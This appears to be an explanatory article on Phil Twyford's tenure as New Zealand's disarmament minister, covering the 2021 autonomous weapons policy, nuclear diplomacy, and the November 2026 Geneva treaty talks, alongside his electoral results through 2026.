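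Twyford's policy was not a ban on all autonomous weapons. For example, navies use Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, as a last defence against incoming missiles. A missile may be only seconds away, so once the crew switches the gun to automatic, it can find, track and fire at a target without another command. That fits Cabinet's definition of an autonomous weapon. The New Zealand Defence Force (2025) said Phalanx was the only such weapon it used, and that some navy ships had carried it for decades. The navy could keep it under Twyford's policy, with controls, because it protects a small area around a ship against a narrow class of fast-moving targets and its crew can turn it off. A weapon that roamed a city for hours choosing targets its commander could not foresee would be a strong candidate for prohibition.

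Most proposals fall somewhere between those two cases, and the policy did not specify how much predictability or control was enough. MFAT set up a working group in 2022 to help with such questions and planned four one-day online meetings a year for officials from the foreign and defence ministries, the Defence Force and the police, with up to eight outside experts from industry, universities, civil society and Māori communities.

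The decision committed New Zealand's diplomats to a position but did not change domestic law or place new limits on the Defence Force. Ministers wanted rules partly so that militaries could gain the weapons' "potential military benefits", a reason Twyford left out of his announcement.

### The objections

Campaigners were mostly pleased. Edwina Hughes, coordinator of the Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, praised the work done to get agreement across government and the technology industry. But the campaign's *NZ Killer Robots Policy Welcome At Critical Juncture* also listed three weaknesses.

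The most serious criticism was that the policy did not ban weapons that target people. The campaign and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted that ban as well as one on weapons that humans could not meaningfully control. The test in Twyford's policy was whether a weapon was predictable and controllable, whatever its target. Because the policy mentioned ethical as well as legal requirements, New Zealand could still have argued later that machines should never select human targets, but it did not have to. The campaigners had the stronger argument. Twyford himself objected to machines deciding to kill people, and a reliable, closely supervised weapon could still do that. The extra ban would also have affected the navy little, since it uses Phalanx mainly against missiles.

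The campaign also feared that states developing these weapons would use guidelines and declarations to put off a treaty. Cabinet responded by requiring that interim steps not prejudice binding rules. This was only a statement of intent, and New Zealand could not stop other states from treating a declaration as sufficient. Still, refusing interim steps might have left it with nothing to support. The talks in Geneva took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which works by consensus, so a few opponents can prevent a negotiation from starting. Twyford's officials had hoped that the CCW's review conference in December 2021 would give the talks a stronger mandate, but it agreed only to more discussion. MFAT's strategy for 2023 described New Zealand as "deeply disappointed" with the lack of results.

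Human Rights Watch had already concluded that the CCW had "served its time" and wanted a separate negotiation like those that produced the landmine and cluster munition treaties. Twyford's policy kept that option open by allowing New Zealand to work in "any other credible fora that emerge", but it did not commit the government to starting one.

The third complaint was the lack of a domestic law. Campaigners argued that a treaty would take years and that Parliament could ban the weapons at home straight away. Twyford put the international effort first, and Cabinet's decision included no plan for legislation. That is a weak answer from someone who had once tried to pass a domestic ban on depleted uranium. A domestic ban would have forced the government to define which weapons were unacceptable and apply that definition to its own forces and companies. That would have been difficult, but it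 might have made New Zealand's case abroad more convincing.

Scholars at the University of Canterbury had predicted much of this in The Conversation in August 2021, when they said the obstacles were "politics and economics". The United States and Australia were investing heavily in autonomous systems and wanted allied forces to work closely together. If New Zealand led a movement against those systems, its forces might be shut out of exercises that used them. New Zealand companies and universities also worked on computer vision, robotics and swarms, which could have military uses elsewhere. The scholars wanted the government to find out what research was under way and which weapons its partners were likely to deploy.

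Twyford replied in his announcement, published by Inside Government, that the policy would preserve "interoperability with key defence partners" and leave the technology sector free to pursue peaceful AI. Interoperability means that forces can share information and fight together using compatible equipment. The scholars had doubted that public opinion would shift the government's cautious position, but the position had changed three months later. They were right about what would limit the change, however. Cabinet noted that New Zealand's close military partners were pursuing these weapons, and it chose a policy that did not rule out all of them.

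The policy also left unresolved how New Zealand would work with Australia, its only formal military ally. In August 2022, Sian Troath argued in the University of Canterbury's *What will Australia’s pursuit of ‘killer robots’ do to the trans-Tasman alliance?* that the two countries might need to clarify their positions. Boeing was developing uncrewed aircraft in Australia to fly alongside crewed ones. New Zealand could work with such aircraft as long as people controlled their weapons. If Australia reduced that control, a New Zealand government would have to decide how to apply its principles to a joint operation.

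### Nuclear weapons after the invasion of Ukraine

Twyford had recorded a "sombre but hopeful" speech for the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, but had to replace it after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In the new version, which MFAT published as *New Zealand Minister for Disarmament and Arms Control*, he condemned the invasion and Russia's nuclear threats. He also told the conference that it was well past time to return to negotiating, which it had not managed to do since the 1990s.

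That June he went to Vienna for the first meeting of members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which New Zealand had ratified in 2018, before he held the portfolio. At a campaigners' forum before the meeting, he said he was the only politician speaking, and he spoke much as he might have at Oxfam. "But we did it," he said of the treaty, according to Inside Government's *NZ Minister addresses nuclear ban forum*.

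He argued that the TPNW could work even though no nuclear-armed state had joined. It had 89 parties and signatories, and he asked the audience to imagine 150. With that many, he said, owning nuclear weapons would become more shameful, and pension funds would stop investing in the companies that make them. The nuclear powers and their allies would grow isolated. Voters in democracies would then elect leaders who favoured abolition, and undemocratic regimes would change over time.

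The early steps are believable, because campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions worked partly through stigma. The last step is mostly hope, because a democracy under public pressure is unlikely to give up its nuclear weapons while Russia, China and North Korea keep theirs, and Twyford offered no way to make those governments change. He was heartened that Sweden and Finland had come to Vienna as observers, but a month earlier both had applied to join NATO, an alliance that relies on nuclear deterrence.

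He was more persuasive in August at the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under the NPT, most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. In *2022 Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation*, Twyford (2022) said all five were modernising their arsenals and had made little real progress in 20 years. Even the smaller steps they had agreed to, such as bringing the nuclear test ban treaty into force, had not happened. They blamed an insecure world, but he thought their weapons helped to make it insecure. He asked why, if the most powerful militaries needed nuclear weapons to feel safe, everyone else shouldn't have them.

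A supporter of deterrence could reply that Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory in the 1990s and Russia later invaded it. Twyford said the invasion had "shattered" the value of nuclear powers' promises not to use their weapons against states without them. This makes disarmament more urgent, but also makes it harder to persuade a frightened government to do without nuclear protection. Russia blocked the conference's final document, which MFAT had considered unambitious.

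### Bombing in cities

The clearest international result of Twyford's time in the job was a declaration on protecting civilians from explosive weapons. Artillery, rockets and large bombs can kill people well beyond their intended target, and in a city many of those people are civilians. In November 2022, 82 countries endorsed the declaration in Dublin, according to *Dublin Conference to Adopt the Political Declaration to Protect Civilians* (2022) by the International Network on Explosive Weapons (INEW), which had campaigned for it for a decade.

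States that endorse the declaration agree to restrict or avoid using explosive weapons in populated areas when they can expect civilian harm. The declaration is not legally binding, and Russia did not endorse it. The United States did, but it would have been much less likely to endorse a treaty. This is some evidence for Twyford's view that non-binding steps can be worthwhile, although endorsement alone does not show that an army has changed how it fights.

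Ireland led the negotiations, which took almost three years, so New Zealand played a supporting role. The Explosive Weapons Monitor's *New Zealand* describes the country as active throughout and among the first to endorse the declaration. Lucy Duncan, New Zealand's disarmament ambassador, spoke for the country in Dublin. New Zealand promised to promote the declaration in the Indo-Pacific.

### Rocket Lab and the limits of the job

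As disarmament minister, Twyford wanted rules to keep conflict out of space. This was awkward because, as economic development minister, he had been responsible for approving launches by Rocket Lab, a US-owned company that sends small rockets into orbit from the Māhia Peninsula. In January 2020, the company launched a satellite for the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites.

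The two positions are not strictly contradictory. New Zealand does not allow launches of payloads that would support nuclear weapons programmes or attack other spacecraft, and a satellite that takes pictures is not a weapon. But armies use satellites to find targets, communicate and guide missiles, so a government can oppose weapons in space while allowing launches that help another country fight better on the ground. A serious space policy would have had to specify how much of that help was acceptable.

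Twyford did not complete a national policy on weapons in space. In July 2022, New Zealand joined an American pledge not to test missiles by destroying satellites, which required no change because it had no such missiles. MFAT's 2023 strategy still treated the national policy as work to be done, and listed the defence force, companies, government agencies and civil society among those with an interest in it. The strategy also noted that New Zealand was one of only 11 countries able to launch into space. This gave it some influence over the rules, and a growing industry that strict rules could hurt.

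Some critics thought Twyford should have begun with New Zealand's own armed forces. When Currie asked him at Otago about disarmament at home, he said his role was "purely international" and that no one in government was questioning the military's basic place. Richard Jackson, who directed the university's National Centre for Peace and Conflict Studies, called this disappointing. Jackson argued that armed forces were irrelevant to protecting people from climate change, pandemics and terrorism, and that their high cost justified a debate about alternatives.

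Calling the Defence Force "irrelevant" was too strong in 2021, when it was helping to run the country's quarantine hotels. But civilians could have done that work, and Jackson's wider question about cost was fair. Twyford could have pointed out that it was a question for Cabinet and the defence minister without dismissing it.

He answered more fully in *Advocating for peace* (Twyford, 2023), an article based on a speech at a military base. He described himself as "something of a de facto minister for peace" and saw no contradiction between that role and modern armed forces. He wrote that forces should make the world safer and that disarmament diplomats needed a realistic understanding of modern warfare to succeed. His autonomous weapons policy is a good example of this. It won the Defence Force's agreement partly by leaving Phalanx alone, and a minister who wanted to abolish the military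 would never have got it through Cabinet.

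## What has happened to him and to his weapons policy since 2023?

Chris Hipkins replaced Jacinda Ardern as prime minister in January 2023. On 31 January, less than a week after taking office, he announced a reshuffle in which Twyford lost all his portfolios. Hipkins said he wanted the government to focus on "bread-and-butter" problems, above all the cost of living, before the election that October. His explanation included no criticism of Twyford's disarmament work, but Twyford was easy to drop because he already sat outside Cabinet and his main portfolio was unrelated to the cost of living. Disarmament went to Nanaia Mahuta, the foreign minister, which reunited the two portfolios that Ardern had separated in 2020.

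The autonomous weapons policy stayed in force because it was a Cabinet decision and did not depend on who held the portfolio.

### Te Atatū by 131 votes

Labour lost the October 2023 election heavily, and Twyford almost lost his seat. He won Te Atatū by 131 votes, with 14,202 to 14,071 for National's Angee Nicholas, according to the Electoral Commission's *Te Atatū* results. Three years earlier his majority had been 10,508. Labour had moved him from fourth on its list to 49th and won only 34 seats, so he would have left Parliament if he had lost Te Atatū.

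He still did better than his party, winning 1,742 more votes than Labour in Te Atatū, where National won the party vote by 14,045 to 12,460. In 2020 he had won 853 fewer votes than Labour, according to the Electoral Commission. So it is hard to blame the narrow result on KiwiBuild or light rail in particular. Voters had turned against Labour, but some who gave their party vote to another party still wanted him as their local MP. He might have won by more if John Tamihere, a former Labour minister who took 1,261 votes for Te Pāti Māori, had not stood.

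### An opposition spokesperson again

National formed a coalition with ACT and New Zealand First in late November. Hipkins, now leader of the opposition, made Twyford spokesperson for immigration and for disarmament and arms control, with an associate role in foreign affairs. Twyford had first held the disarmament and foreign affairs roles in 2008.

His return to foreign policy had already been rough. Early that month he spoke at a rally in Auckland in support of Palestinians and condemned the violence of both Hamas and the Israeli military. The crowd booed him off the stage. He said afterwards that he had probably borne the brunt of people's frustration that politicians were not doing more to stop the war. He supported a Palestinian state alongside Israel and declined to join the Green MP Chlöe Swarbrick in chanting "From the river to the sea", which he thought unhelpful. His position was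 conventional for a Labour politician, but the people at the rally wanted much more.

Twyford appears to have said little in public about autonomous weapons or military AI since he left the ministry. One likely reason is that the new government kept his policy, which left him little to criticise as an opposition spokesperson. He could still have pressed ministers on how hard they were working for a treaty, or on the domestic ban that campaigners wanted, though he had not proposed such a ban himself as minister.

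There was more to disagree about in AUKUS, the defence partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States. Its first part will supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, which New Zealand's nuclear-free law would keep out of the country's waters. The National-led government considered joining the second part, which covers sharing military technology, including AI and autonomous systems. Winston Peters, foreign minister again, said in 2024 that the government was a long way from a decision. Labour ruled out joining at the end of that year, but Hipkins made the announcement, not Twyford.

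Joining the second part would not by itself have broken the 2021 policy, but officials would have had to decide which shared projects the policy allowed.

By the 2026 campaign, Twyford's pitch to voters included almost nothing about weapons. On his candidate page, the New Zealand Labour Party called him its immigration spokesperson and mentioned disarmament only as a past portfolio. The page gave more space to understaffing at Waitākere Hospital, help for west Aucklanders affected by the 2023 floods, public transport, and investment in film studios. One would expect that emphasis from a candidate who had kept his last seat by 131 votes.

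### The policy under a new government

The National-led government reaffirmed the autonomous weapons policy in 2024. This was less predictable than it may look now, because Peters had been doubtful about a ban when he was disarmament minister, and his party and ACT were both in the coalition. Governments often drop their predecessors' foreign policy initiatives quietly by giving them no staff time, and the new government could have done the same with almost no political damage.

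New Zealand also told the United Nations in 2024 that it wanted legally binding rules but thought a blanket ban was unlikely to win broad support. Cabinet had never asked for a blanket ban. It had agreed to seek a prohibition on some autonomous weapons and rules for the rest, although the 2024 statement sounds weaker than Twyford's language in 2021.

The reasoning did change, however. In 2021 Cabinet rejected a total ban because it thought some autonomous weapons were acceptable and even useful, while the 2024 argument was about what other countries would accept. That is a less stable basis for a policy, since a government could use it to abandon any prohibition that Russia or the United States disliked. But a government that opposes a ban only for lack of support would also have no reason to keep opposing it if the support appeared.

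There is some evidence that New Zealand was right about the numbers. About 30 states had called for a ban by 2021. In November 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number in favour of a treaty of some kind at 98. The two counts measure different things, and opinion had moved between them, but many governments that would not accept a total ban were evidently willing to support binding rules.

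### What happened in Geneva in November 2026

In 2023 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) asked a group of government experts to work out the elements of an "instrument" on autonomous weapons in time for the next review conference, in 2026. They deliberately left open whether it would be a treaty or something weaker. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted a legally binding agreement by the end of 2026.

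New Zealand was one of the more ambitious governments going into the conference. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that it joined Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and Panama in proposing that countries start negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting, says the group wanted a binding treaty negotiated within a year. New Zealand was doing what Twyford's policy had called for, nearly four years after he lost the portfolio and under a government he opposed.

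The proposal failed. The conference ended on the morning of Saturday 21 November, after all-night talks, with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but countries did not commit to making it binding. The CCW's 128 members decide by consensus, and *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Russia blocked the negotiation. Campaigners also blamed the United States, which wants more freedom to develop such weapons.

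No treaty on autonomous weapons is under negotiation. Diplomats have permission to draft a text, which is a small advance on listing its elements. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty. The half-empty view seems more accurate, because the text needs the agreement of the same governments that refused to promise a treaty, and they can insist that it remain a set of voluntary guidelines.

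The result also shows a weakness in New Zealand's 2024 argument. A moderate proposal should attract more countries than a ban, and this one did. But under a consensus rule, winning over the ninety-eighth country achieves very little if Russia still objects. Broad support would matter much more in a forum that decides by majority vote.

Some campaigners want to move the issue to such a forum. In its statement *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, called for the issue to be taken elsewhere. The UN General Assembly could start negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Willing states could also negotiate separately, as some did over landmines. The 2021 policy leaves New Zealand free to join either.

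The case for moving the talks out of the CCW is that twelve years there have produced no rules, while the technology has kept improving. Activists told ABC News that drones able to strike targets independently had already been used in a few conflicts, though not widely. The case against is that Russia and the United States, whose weapons are among those that matter most, would probably stay out of a treaty made elsewhere. Campaigners reply that the landmine treaty changed the behaviour of some countries that never joined it. The comparison is limited, because landmines are fairly cheap and replaceable, and anyone who digs one up can tell what it is. A drone that chooses its own targets may look exactly like one that waits for a person's command, so it would be harder to catch and shame a government that used it. Even so, a treaty without the major powers would bind its members and settle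 how much human control they consider enough, which another two years of talks in Geneva may not do.

### Henderson and an unfinished election

A boundary review abolished Twyford's old seat, Te Atatū, before the 2026 election. It also created Henderson, which combined several Te Atatū suburbs, including Rānui and Swanson, with Massey and a small area to the north. Twyford stood in Henderson for Labour on 7 November, again against Nicholas.

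This time he won easily. He led by 6,213 votes in the preliminary count and by 7,638 in the official result on 27 November, with 16,580 votes (49 per cent) to Nicholas's 8,942. The new boundaries make comparison with 2023 unreliable, but Labour was much stronger in Henderson, where it won 44 per cent of the party vote, than nationally, where it won just under 30 per cent. Twyford again received more votes than Labour did in the electorate, this time by 1,269. He needed to win the seat to stay in Parliament, because Labour had ranked him 39th on its list and took 36 seats.

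The national result was much less clear. MacManus (2026) explained in *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?* that National, ACT and New Zealand First won 65 of the 130 seats in the final count, one short of a majority. Labour, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori won 58, and Opportunity, a centrist party, won the other seven. Labour won the most party votes, but National and Te Pāti Māori won more electorates than their party votes entitled them to. They kept the extra seats, which made this the largest Parliament in the country's history and left National with 40 MPs.

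National's last chance of governing without Opportunity was for recounts to overturn Labour's narrow wins in Wairarapa and Hamilton East. On 5 December judges confirmed both results, according to News Wire's *Labour keeps Wairarapa and Hamilton East after recounts* (2026). Labour won Wairarapa by 71 votes.

Christopher Luxon, National's leader, was still caretaker prime minister that day, and no new government had been formed. During the campaign he had repeatedly promised not to work with Opportunity, but he abandoned the promise after the final count. *Kingmaker or spoiler?* (Oliver, 2026) reports that he first met its leader, Qiulae Wong, on 29 November, and that his office called the meeting constructive. With four parties involved, an agreement before the new year was unlikely.

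Labour could not form a majority even with Opportunity's support, because the four parties together would have had only 65 seats. Twyford will therefore spend this term in opposition unless the talks fail and lead to another election. He began the term as the MP for Henderson, and Labour has not yet decided which portfolios its MPs will shadow once a new government forms.
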